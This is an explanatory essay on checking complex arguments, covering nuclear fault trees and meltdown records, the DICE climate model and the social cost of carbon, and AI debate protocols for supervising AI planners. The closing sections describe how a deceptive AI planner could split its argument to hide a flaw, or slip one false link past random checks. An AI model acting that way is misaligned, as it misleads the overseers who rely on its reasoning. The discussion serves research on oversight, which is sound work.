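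This accident combined a disturbance to normal running, a small loss of coolant and human error. The study had ranked all three as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the Commission was neglecting them. The analysis therefore already included the broad pathway, but its trees coped less well with operators who misunderstood what was happening and throttled back a working system. The Lewis committee had listed this possibility too, calling it "intrinsically hard to analyze". Slovic and colleagues blame the repeated misdiagnoses on poor training and the design of the control room.

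At Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators and much of its electrical equipment. The cores of three reactors melted. The committee's 1978 list of eight shared causes had included "floods, tsunamis", so this pathway was also known. But the plant's owners had planned for a wave of about 6 metres, and the water reached about 14. Analysts can list a cause and still leave a plant unprepared for it if they badly underestimate its size.

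Fukushima also exposed the limits analysts had set on what they studied. Most risk studies looked at one reactor at a time, but explosions at one Fukushima reactor delayed work on its neighbours. A pool of used fuel also caused alarm, though it turned out to still hold water. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, had criticised plants' risk studies for considering only damage to the reactor core and ignoring such pools.

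### Comparing the forecast with the record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. One American reactor has melted down. Worldwide, five reactors have melted down in three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The last column below shows how often chance would produce at least that many if the study's rate applied to every reactor and each event were independent.

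| What is counted | Observed | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors melted | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 | 8% |
| Reactors melted worldwide | 5 | 1 | 0.4% |

The forecast looks acceptable in the first row, doubtful in the second and wrong in the third. But the 0.4% is calculated as if the three Fukushima meltdowns were independent, when one tsunami caused all three. Counting accidents instead of reactors fixes this but hides that one cause can destroy several reactors, which people living nearby would want to know.

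People also disagree about which reactors belong in the comparison. The study covered American reactors cooled by ordinary water. Chernobyl's design was very different, and few American plants are at risk from a tsunami. Someone who excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima for these reasons is left with the first row, where a single event is weak evidence. But excluding each accident because of its special features would make any forecast look good. Some counts also add earlier accidents that melted a little fuel, such as the one at the experimental Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966.

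The industry's researchers had been more confident than the Lewis committee. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* defended earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, which works for power companies. It argued that the study's results were at most four times too optimistic and most likely quite pessimistic. Four times the study's rate is 1 in 5,000. The worldwide record is about 1 in 6,700 counting accidents, or 1 in 4,000 counting reactors, so the claimed maximum was about right, but the claim that the results were pessimistic now looks wrong, at least outside the United States.

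### A car that will not start

Engineers choose the branches of a fault tree, and other people then have to judge whether anything is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people judge this, using a tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

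Other students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Their instructions warned that the remaining categories probably didn't cover everything. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the, removed branches' whole share into "all other problems". The experimenters also tested professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. The final column below shows the calculated answers people would have given if they had divided the failures as though the missing branches didn't exist.

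| Group and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | Correct after pruning | If missing branches were ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 16.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 9.7% |

The students in the first row moved only 16% of the missing share into "other", so they answered almost as if cars had no starters or ignition systems. The group in the second row moved 28%. In another experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. A regulator who looks at an incomplete tree may therefore underestimate the total risk as well as misjudge its causes.

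The mechanics moved 41% of the missing share, more than twice as much as students who saw the same tree, so it seems harsh of Slovic and colleagues to describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

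In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people adjust so little: availability (unlisted causes don't come to mind), ambiguity (it is unclear which causes belong under which heading) and credibility (people trust the tree they are given). The original instructions may have encouraged this trust by presenting the tree as showing the "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting. People who believed this had good reason to keep their estimates for "other" low.

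If a policy reviewer overlooks unlisted causes simply because they don't come to mind, the reviewer could write down possible pathways before looking at the planner's list. If the reviewer overlooks them because of misplaced trust in the list, the reviewer also needs grounds for believing that the planner tried to be complete. This is hardest to establish when the planner gains by leaving something out.

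### Living with an incomplete tree

Lewis and colleagues doubted that analysts could show they had covered every shared-cause failure. They recommended working on the events that start such failures, including fires, floods and earthquakes, because the number of these events is limited. A plant that keeps a fire from spreading between cable trays is safer even if nobody has worked out every accident the fire could cause.

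The Commission also changed how outsiders check risk studies. In 1989 it set up a special committee to review the methods and conclusions of the five-plant successor to WASH-1400. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the Commission made plant owners calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards. The Commission now expects owners who want to use a risk study to support a licence change to have had the study peer-reviewed against a published standard.

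The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats uncertainty about what a risk study leaves out as separate from uncertainty about failure rates or models. If a plant's study omits a known hazard, such as flooding, the owner can analyse it, show with deliberately pessimistic figures that it wouldn't change the decision, or use the study only for decisions the hazard doesn't affect. None of these options works for a hazard nobody has thought of, so the Commission also requires safety margins and several layers of protection, even where the calculated risk is low.

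After Fukushima, regulators ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators for cooling the fuel if the installed equipment fails. The crew can use these after a flood, a fire or an event nobody anticipated. A city could similarly protect itself by keeping the authority to halt a preschool expansion if the primary schools start to get worse, whatever the reason.

Defenders of fault trees say their main value is showing which weak points to fix first. WASH-1400 drew attention to small leaks and human error when regulators worried mostly about the largest pipes breaking. In one of the two reactors it examined, automatically stopping certain pumps cut the calculated chance of a melt by a factor of ten in accidents where the reactor failed to shut down. Many other reactors lacked this feature in 1975, and Lewis and colleagues found some still lacked it three years later. Removing an accident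 path with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year makes a reactor safer by that amount, however many other paths the analysts have missed.

This is a good argument, but the ranking also depends on the tree being right. In the two-pump example, an analyst who overlooked the shared cable tray would recommend buying a third pump, when rerouting one cable would help far more. Fire did not rank near the top before Browns Ferry.

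No American power reactor has melted since 1979, in about 4,500 reactor-years. Operators' training, control rooms and equipment also improved over that period, so it is hard to tell how much fault trees helped. Even if the true rate had been one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years throughout, there would have been an 80% chance of seeing none. At one per 4,000, the chance would still have been 32%.

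## A climate policy optimiser revised part by part

American reactors add about a hundred reactor-years to their record every year, but a climate plan can be tried on only one planet, and many of its results will arrive after everyone who chose it has died. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel prize in 2018, has spent more than thirty years building the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE), a set of equations that a computer solves to find how fast the world should cut greenhouse gas emissions.

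Economists can replace one part of DICE and see how its recommendation changes. The 2016 version recommended letting the world warm by 3.5 °C by 2100, although governments had agreed in Paris a year earlier to keep warming well below 2 °C. Since then, revisions by Nordhaus and by his critics have lowered the recommended warming by 0.9 to 2.1 °C.

### How DICE reaches its advice

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the 2023 version. Its core equations, slightly simplified, are:

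| Part | Equation |
|---|---|
| Economy | Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7 |
| Emissions | E = (1 − μ)(σY + emissions from land use) |
| Carbon and heat | F = 3.93 × log₂(M / M₁₇₆₅) + other gases |
| Damages | Ω = 0.00347 × T² |
| Cost of cutting emissions | Λ = θ × μ^2.6 |
| Welfare | W = sum over all years of D × L × c^(1−η) / (1 − η) |

The calculation runs in a loop:

1. Capital (K), labour (L) and productivity (A) produce the world's output. Each dollar of output before losses (Y) brings σ tonnes of carbon dioxide, and policy removes a share μ of the emissions.
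2. Some of the carbon stays in the air, which raises the amount there from its level in 1765 to M and traps extra heat (F). Each doubling of M eventually warms the world by 3.0 °C, although the oceans delay this.
3. Warming of T degrees destroys a share Ω of output. At 3 °C the loss is 3.1%.
4. Cutting emissions uses up another share, Λ. Removing all emissions would have cost 11% of output in 2020 (this is θ) and would cost 2.7% in 2100. Because of the exponent, removing half of them costs only about a sixth as much as removing all.
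5. People invest part of what remains (Q) and consume the rest, which comes to c per person. W adds up the well-being of every generation, multiplied by a discount factor D that shrinks with time.

The computer searches for the path of μ and of investment that makes W as large as possible. On that path, removing the last tonne costs as much as the harm it prevents. In DICE the composition claim is a program that anyone can run, whereas most planners leave it implicit.

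### A million dollars of damage in 100 years

Discounting converts future damage into today's money. In the simplest version the yearly rate is

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the rate at which the weight given to well-being falls over time, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020) compare Nordhaus's values in the 2016 model with the median answers from a survey of 173 experts.

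Suppose warming does $1 million of damage 100 years from now, when growth of 2% a year has made people 7.2 times as rich.

| | Nordhaus | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| η | 1.45 | 1 |
| Weight because the victims live later | 0.226 | 0.607 |
| Weight because the victims are richer | 0.057 | 0.138 |
| Value today of $1 million of damage | $12,800 | $83,800 |

The last row multiplies the million dollars by both weights. Spending $50,000 today to prevent the damage would be a waste of money by Nordhaus's values and a bargain by the median expert's, even if the two agreed on every fact about the climate.

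They would also have to agree on a growth forecast. If consumption grows by 1% a year instead of 2%, Nordhaus's own values for δ and η give a damage figure of $53,300, and the project becomes worthwhile.

### From 3.5 °C to 1.4 °C

Hänsel and colleagues kept the structure of DICE-2016 and replaced its parts one at a time, leaving each change in place as they made the next. The table shows the model's recommended warming for 2100.

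| Changes so far | Nordhaus's discounting | Median expert's discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 °C | 2.4 °C |
| New climate equations and higher damages | 2.2 °C | 1.7 °C |
| Lower emissions of other greenhouse gases | 2.0 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Earlier carbon removal, and a limit on how fast emissions can fall | 2.0 °C | 1.4 °C |

With Nordhaus's discounting, the new climate equations lowered the recommended warming by about half a degree, and the higher damages lowered it by another 0.8 degrees. When the finished model was run with each of the 173 experts' values, warming stayed below 2 °C in 76% of the runs and below 1.5 °C in 32%.

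The effect of the discounting update depends on the order in which the updates are made. Switching to the median expert's discounting values lowers the recommended temperature by 1.1 °C in the original model, but by only 0.5 °C after the climate and damage updates. Hänsel and colleagues call discounting the update with the largest effect on the recommended temperature, but in that order its effect is smaller than the 0.8 °C reduction from the damage update.

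On their own, the new climate and damage equations lower the recommendation by 1.3 °C, and the new discounting lowers it by 1.1 °C. Together they lower it by 1.8 °C, less than the 2.4 °C sum of their separate effects. Separate trials of teacher training and class size would miss this kind of interaction. A likely reason for it is that the last cuts in emissions cost the most, so a recommendation that is already low is hard to lower further.

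The new carbon cycle lowered the recommended warming under Nordhaus's discounting but raised it under the median expert's. A reviewer who examined only the carbon cycle could establish that the new equations were better, but not whether they would make the recommended policy stricter or looser.

The old carbon equations were a linear approximation fitted to much larger total emissions than the Paris targets allow. At low emissions, they overstated how much each tonne adds to the carbon in the air, which made low temperatures seem unattainable. The error mattered less on the high-emission path that DICE-2016 recommended, and became important only when other revisions lowered the recommended emissions.

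Some of the updates are open to dispute. The old model treated the effect of gases such as methane as a fixed input. Hänsel and colleagues substituted a lower path from a scenario with strict climate policy, so the model includes these cuts but not their cost. Their damage estimate, 6.7% of output at 3 °C instead of 2.1%, comes from a review by Howard and Sterner. Earlier reviews had counted estimates that were not independent of one another, and Howard and Sterner corrected for this. Barrage and Nordhaus also drew on Howard and Sterner for a pessimistic scenario and chose 9%.

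### Nordhaus's own revision

In the 2023 version, Barrage and Nordhaus adopted a carbon cycle of the same type that Hänsel and colleagues had used. They also allowed other gases to be controlled at a cost and almost doubled the damages. The recommended warming fell to 2.6 °C, compared with 3.6 °C under current policies. Both temperatures are measured relative to 1765 and are slightly higher than on the usual 1850–1900 baseline.

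The damage figure of 3.1% of output at 3 °C has three components. Published studies account for 1.6 points, and one study of tipping points, such as thawing permafrost, adds 1.0. The remaining 0.5 is the modellers' allowance for everything else, including effects that nobody has measured reliably.

The working paper *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) gives slightly different headline results but shows how the recommendation changes with each assumption. The social cost of carbon in the last column is the total harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, discounted to the year of emission.

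| Assumption | Recommended warming in 2100 | Social cost of carbon in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The modellers' own choices | 2.7 °C | $53 |
| Discount rate of 5% | 3.0 °C | $33 |
| Discount rate of 3% | 2.6 °C | $87 |
| Discount rate of 2% | 2.2 °C | $170 |
| Discount rate of 1% | 1.9 °C | $429 |
| Damages of 9% at 3 °C | 1.9 °C | $132 |

In this version, current policies lead to 3.8 °C, so the recommendation in every row is to do much more than governments do now. The discount rate matters for choosing between 2 °C and 3 °C, but not for deciding whether to strengthen current policy.

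The exact target also matters less than one might expect from the debate over it. In the published version, the best policy is worth $120 trillion more than current policy, and a 2 °C limit is worth $107 trillion more. The $13 trillion difference is about 0.2% of the total value of future consumption. Welfare, at least as DICE measures it, varies so little near the optimum that a modest change in a parameter can move the best temperature a long way.

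All the policy runs assume that every country takes part and charges the same price for emissions. Barrage and Nordhaus call this highly optimistic. The assumption makes each target look cheaper than it would be if some countries refused.

### What a tonne of carbon dioxide costs

For more than a decade, American agencies estimated a regulation's climate benefit by multiplying the tonnes of carbon dioxide it would prevent by the social cost of carbon. At $51 a tonne, an efficiency standard for refrigerators that prevents a million tonnes has a climate benefit of $51 million. Agencies used such figures for more than 60 major regulations, according to *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022).

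In 2017 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the models behind the federal figure had fallen behind the research. They proposed dividing the calculation into four modules, so that specialists could update each one:

1. Forecasts of population and economic growth give a path for emissions.
2. A climate model turns emissions into warming and sea-level rise.
3. Damage functions turn these into money.
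4. Discounting turns future losses into one present value.

Rennert and colleagues followed this plan to build a model called GIVE. They ran it 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The average result was $185 a tonne, and 90% of the results fell between $44 and $413. They also showed the steps from DICE-2016's estimate to their own.

| Change | Social cost of carbon | Increase |
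|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | $44 | |
| New forecasts and climate model, with a 3% discount rate | $59 | $15 |
| Damages estimated sector by sector | $80 | $21 |
| Discount rate lowered to 2% | $185 | $105 |

Rennert and colleagues attribute 74% of the total increase to the lower discount rate. But they changed the rate last, after the other changes had already raised the estimated damages. Lowering it multiplied the estimate by 2.3. If it had multiplied the original $44 by the same factor, making this change first would have added about $58, or 41% of the increase. A reviewer should therefore treat the shares in such a breakdown as dependent on the order of the changes.

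The modules also show what makes up the $185. Deaths from heat contribute $90 and losses in farming $84. Sea-level rise adds only $2, partly because the model assumes that coastal regions will adapt in the best possible way. Energy use is the only other sector included, so the total leaves out other damage, such as harm to wildlife.

In December 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a similar estimate, $190 a tonne at a 2% rate. President Trump withdrew the older federal estimates in January 2025 and disbanded the group of agencies that had produced them. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to the National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency argued mainly that the law never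 authorised such standards and that removing all emissions from American vehicles would have no material effect on the global climate by 2100. In September it also rescinded its limits on power plants, as Law360's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule* reported. The courts have yet to decide whether the EPA may abandon climate regulation altogether.

No revision of DICE could answer the argument about legal authority, but the model is relevant to the argument about size. Even a tiny change in world temperature can cost a great deal when it affects billions of people for centuries, and the social cost of carbon is designed to add up such effects.

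### Five years of data from Uzbekistan

Reviewers have found a serious error in a recent estimate of climate damages. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature*. They estimated that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025). They used four decades of records from about 1,600 regions to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth, then projected those effects forward.

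In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* (Woodward and Ballard, 2025) reports that economic data for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999 had distorted the study's results. The study forecast that climate change would cut world output by 62% by 2100, but the forecast fell to 23% when Uzbekistan was excluded.

The researchers corrected the data and changed their method. They also accounted for the tendency of neighbouring regions to have good and bad years together, which means that 1,600 regions provide less evidence than 1,600 independent ones would. According to the retraction note, as quoted by the conservative blog Legal Insurrection (2025), these revisions widened the forecast range of mid-century losses from 11–29% to 6–31%, and lowered the probability that damages would differ between high and low emissions by 2050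 from 99% to 90%.

*Nature* considered these changes too large for a correction. The researchers retracted the study on 3 December 2025 and said they would submit a new version, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). They maintain that climate damages exceed the cost of ambitious emissions cuts. The revised range is consistent with that claim, but new reviewers still have to examine the method used to produce it.

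A network of central banks and financial supervisors had already based the damages in its climate scenarios on the flawed study, as the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* describes. Replaceable modules make it easy to adopt new research quickly, including research that is wrong. Recalculating the result with each country left out in turn takes little work, and it would have exposed the problem here before anyone else used the numbers.

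### What evidence can settle

Evidence is strongest for the climate equations. Scientists can compare them with past temperatures and with much larger climate models, and DICE now has a short track record. The 1992 version projected 399 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air and 1.17 °C of warming by 2015. Barrage and Nordhaus put the actual figures at 402 parts per million and 1.15 °C. The match is impressive but partly lucky, because the same version overestimated emissions by 16%. They call the model's history of economic output projections "a complete disaster", although much of the error comes from a change in how economists compare currencies.

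Damages at high warming are much harder to learn about. Barrage and Nordhaus fitted their damage equation to estimates for warming of up to 4 °C and warn against using it beyond that. Very different equations can give similar losses in the range where there are data. Suppose damages rise with the fourth power of temperature instead of the square, and both versions give a loss of 3.1% of output at 3 °C. At 2 °C the loss is 1.4% with the square and 0.6% with the fourth power, a difference that is hard to detect among everything else that affects an economy. At 6 °C the loss is 12.5% with the square and 50% with the fourth power.

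No measurement can show how much the well-being of people in 2126 should count today. A survey can show what 173 experts think about δ, but being the median doesn't make an answer right. Nordhaus chooses values that match the returns people accept in financial markets. Those returns are facts, but using them to weigh the interests of people who aren't yet born is a moral choice.

The discount rate depends partly on empirical claims, which a reviewer would miss by setting the whole rate aside as a matter of ethics. In the 2023 model, Barrage and Nordhaus start with a safe return of 2% and add half of a 5% risk premium, because they estimate that climate spending shares about half the risk of ordinary investment. The resulting rate is 4.5% at first and declines later. They admit that the evidence for "half" is thin. If the share were zero, the rate would start at about 2%, and a constant rate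 of 2% raises the social cost of carbon from $66 to $176 in the published results.

Other value judgements are easier to overlook because they have no symbol of their own. In DICE, η makes a dollar count for less when it goes to someone richer, but only in comparisons between people living at different times. The model has a single average consumer for the whole world, so a dollar lost by a farmer in Bangladesh today counts the same as a dollar lost by a banker in New York.

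### Pindyck's objection

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) that models like DICE are close to useless for setting a carbon price. Their builders can choose the discount rate and the damage function almost freely, so they can get almost any answer. In his view, the models also provide little information about catastrophic warming, which he considered the most important reason to act, and their equations give a false impression of precision.

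The 2023 results partly support him. Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 1% multiplies the social cost of carbon by thirteen, and DICE estimates the damages from extreme warming by extending a curve past the data.

Barrage and Nordhaus reply that a model need not copy the world in detail. They argue that a small model can show clearly how consumption today trades off against consumption later, and that more detail often adds little. They also find that models give similar results when they use the same discount rate. At 2%, for example, DICE gives $176 and GIVE gives $185.

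That agreement is less reassuring because the two models attribute much of their damage to different sources. Nearly half of the damage in DICE comes from tipping points and an allowance the modellers added, while 94% of the damage in GIVE comes from heat deaths and farming. If both lists are partly right, the true total could be higher than either model's estimate.

Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly about the chance and cost of very bad outcomes. Hänsel and colleagues note that experts in such surveys have estimated the damage from 3 °C of warming at around 10% of output or more. But the experts have no more data on a world 5 °C warmer than the modellers do, and anyone who uses their answers to set a carbon price still has to choose a discount rate. Pindyck's objection is a good reason not to put much trust in any single price per tonne, but a weaker reason to give up the models,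 because a reviewer can change each doubtful assumption in them and see what happens.

### Where the modules meet

Some philosophers of science doubt that anyone can test the parts of a complex model separately. In DICE, the connections between modules do cause problems that a specialist looking at only one module could miss.

Climate damages can also affect growth. DICE subtracts damage from each year's output, so a hot year mostly reduces that year's income. Hänsel and colleagues cite research suggesting that warming also harms capital and slows growth directly. If warming cut growth from 2% to 1% a year, each dollar lost in 100 years would count about four times as much by Nordhaus's values, because the victims would be poorer. But DICE treats damage as a percentage of output, and output would be smaller, so the same percentage loss would be a smaller dollar loss and count only about 1.6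 times as much. With the median expert's η of 1, the two effects would cancel. Whether an error in the growth forecast matters here therefore depends on η, a value judgement in a different module.

DICE also leaves out the effect of policy on innovation. In the model, clean technology gets cheaper at a fixed rate whatever governments do. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge overwhelming evidence that innovation responds to prices and regulation, but they say economists don't yet understand the relationship well enough to model it. If a carbon price makes later emissions cuts cheaper, DICE underestimates the value of starting early. An engineer could check every current cost in the abatement module, find them all correct, and still miss this omission.

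Computers make some interactions much easier to find in a model than in a city. Hänsel and colleagues made seven kinds of update, which can be combined in 128 ways. Barrage and Nordhaus report that DICE-2023 solves eleven scenarios in 12 seconds. At that speed, all 128 combinations would take a little over two minutes. Comparing the results would reveal how each update changes the effect of every other, but not what happens if a carbon price speeds up innovation, because none of the 128 versions would contain that link.

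## When the planner chooses how its argument is divided

Hänsel and colleagues could examine DICE piece by piece because they could read its equations and choose which ones to change. A city that gets its preschool plan from an AI system may also have to let the system divide the argument for the plan. If the system is trying to get the plan accepted, it can choose a division that makes the weak point hard to find. AI debate is a proposed way to supervise such a planner. A second AI system is rewarded for exposing flaws in the planner's argument, and a person decides which system is right.

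### How a debate narrows to one claim

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action. A human judge then picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In the version that matters most for long arguments, the debate goes like this:

1. The planner divides its claim into sub-claims.
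2. The challenger picks one that it thinks is false.
3. The planner divides that sub-claim further, and the challenger picks again.
4. When a claim is small enough for a person to judge, the judge rules on it, and that ruling decides the whole debate.

For the preschool plan, the challenger might pick the claim that free places bring more children into preschool. The planner divides this into "most of the city's young children attend no preschool now" and "their parents will apply". The challenger picks the claim about attendance, and the judge rules on the forty-year forecast after checking that claim against one table in the enrolment records.

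Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. But perfect play requires debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always tell which sub-claim is false.

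### Errors that neither side could find

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI looked for ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). All the participants were people. Debaters who knew physics argued for the right and wrong answers to physics problems, and non-experts judged them. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that many of the first judges, hired online, were inattentive or reasoned badly. The team then accepted only people who answered five out of five critical reasoning questions correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

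Debaters defending wrong answers could dodge questions in a free discussion, so the team made both sides state definite claims and objections and pick one to pursue. But a worse problem remained, because a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one could say only that each step had a small chance of being false. Mathematicians can likewise quickly prove that some very large numbers are not prime without being able to factor them.

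Honest arguments could look much the same. The team wrote out less than half of one, and it already contained around 30 claims. The two sides' probabilities for its final claims differed by about four points at most (roughly 100% against 96%), and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask of a judge. With either kind of argument, one debater says it is sound, the other says there must be a mistake somewhere, and almost any step the judge examines is correct.

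An honest expert can't always give a shorter argument. An economist who has watched twenty school reforms may be rightly confident that the next one will disappoint, but might need hundreds of claims to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

Barnes and Christiano give no success rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Their experiments show that skilled people can run into this problem, but not how often. They concluded that a reviewer should trust a long argument only if random checks would expose a flaw. The argument must be short enough to search or robust enough to fail only if it contains many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

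### True claims that mislead together

A debater could also mislead the judge with claims that were each correct but together suggested a wrong conclusion. The rules made the honest debater pick one claim to dispute, even though none of them was wrong.

To fix this, the team added a question to every round: given these claims, which answer to the main question is better? An honest debater could then challenge the inference instead of an individual claim. The team called this a "meta-debate", and it lets debaters dispute the composition claim like any other. In a debate about the heart-rhythm drugs, a challenger could have accepted that the drugs suppress extra beats and that people with fewer extra beats live longer, but still denied that the drugs save lives.

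Debate has an advantage here over a reviewer working alone. People reviewing an incomplete fault tree mostly fail to notice the missing branches, but a challenger has a reason to name one, and the judge then only has to decide whether it matters. The challenger must still know about the missing branch and be able to convince the judge.

Claims that can't all be true together caused a similar difficulty. Suppose a planner says that a tuition subsidy will produce many more graduates and that graduates' pay won't fall. The challenger is sure one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so gives each a probability of 50%. A judge who multiplies the two probabilities will think there is a 25% chance that both claims are true, although the challenger believes there is no chance. Barnes and Christiano had debaters judge each claim assuming the planner's earlier claims were true. The challenger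 can then give 50% to the first claim and 0% to the second.

### Doubting a claim without finding the error

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) changed the rules so that the challenger no longer has to find the error. The planner (the "prover" in the paper) still divides the claim, but its opponent, the estimator, only gives each sub-claim a probability of being true. The planner then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. It gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it has the direction right, and loses points if it doesn't. The planner and estimator repeat this until a human judge rules on the last claim.

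One round shows the idea. A planner offers ten sub-claims. Both sides know that exactly one is false, and neither knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%, and the planner picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the sub-claim is true and the planner gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and the planner loses 0.9. On average it gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so it gains nothing from an error that it can't locate itself.

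Even when all ten sub-claims are true, the estimator can give each one a probability of 90%, as if one of them were false. These probabilities are consistent with a false conclusion, but each is only 10 percentage points from the truth, so an honest planner gains very little by correcting one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore guarantees success only for planners whose arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. In a chain where every link is needed, ρ is the number of links, because the links' probabilities of error can add up, as they do in a safety case.

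An honest planner can earn at least a known minimum if it has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim correctly. If its only argument is unstable, the protocol rejects that argument along with the dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, though a city could lose a good policy this way.

Their proof that a dishonest planner fails also has practical limits. It holds on average over many questions, while a city wants to know about one policy. It shows that a good enough estimator exists, but their procedure for constructing one needs the true answers. Their upper bound on how much computing the estimator needs grows roughly eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a round. In an earlier version, the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three co-authors later found and fixed. The two systems must also be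 about equally capable. In a discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Irving said that a much stronger planner could use arguments its opponent had no defence against.

Barnes also commented there that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether hidden errors are a problem for methods that divide arguments. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading". She and Christiano had asked how to tell a sound long argument from an unsound one, whereas a judge could always avoid being misled by ignoring every argument that might hide an error. In her view, the new protocol did not solve their original examples, and it ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate. A causal chain is such an argument. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with arguments that drew on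 more independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with her comment and hoped for more experiments with people.

### Rejecting an argument that is too fragile

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let the challenger object to the division itself. The planner divides its claim and says which sub-claims are true. The challenger then calculates the sensitivity of the decomposition, which measures how easily a few wrong answers could overturn the conclusion. If it exceeds a limit set in advance, the planner loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. The challenger never needs to know which sub-claims are false.

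Their example is a claim that people would accept if most of the published papers on it were sound and supported it. Suppose there are 90 papers and the planner says that 60 support the claim. If the conclusion is false, at least 15 of those 60 must be unsound or fail to support the claim, leaving no more than 45, which is not a majority. Checking one of the 60 at random therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing a false conclusion. With ten random checks, the chance of missing it is less than 6%.

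Now suppose there are 99 papers and the planner says that 50 support the claim. A single bad paper among the 50 overturns the majority. One random check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and the challenger must check all 50 to be certain.

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Each sub-claim gets a weight, so that every set of wrong answers that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 60 papers out of 90, a weight of 1/15 on each of the 60 is enough, so ρ = 60/15 = 4. With 50 out of 99, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 50. If the challenger picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, it finds an error in a false argument with probability at least 1/ρ.

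This is the same condition as stability, so the new protocol covers the same arguments as the 2025 one. But the new protocol's guarantee holds for each question separately. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the earlier estimator had to adapt to its opponent.

### One false link in twenty

In a causal chain where all n links are needed, any one false link overturns the conclusion. Every link needs a weight of 1, so ρ = n. If exactly one link is false, one random check finds it with a probability of 1/n, and k different checks miss it with a probability of

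(n − k) / n

A reviewer who checks 5 links out of 20 misses the false one 75% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the reviewer must check 19.

Several false links are easier to find than one. If four of the twenty were false, five random checks would miss all of them only about 28% of the time. A careless planner may well make four mistakes, but a deceptive planner needs only one false link and can make sure the other nineteen are sound.

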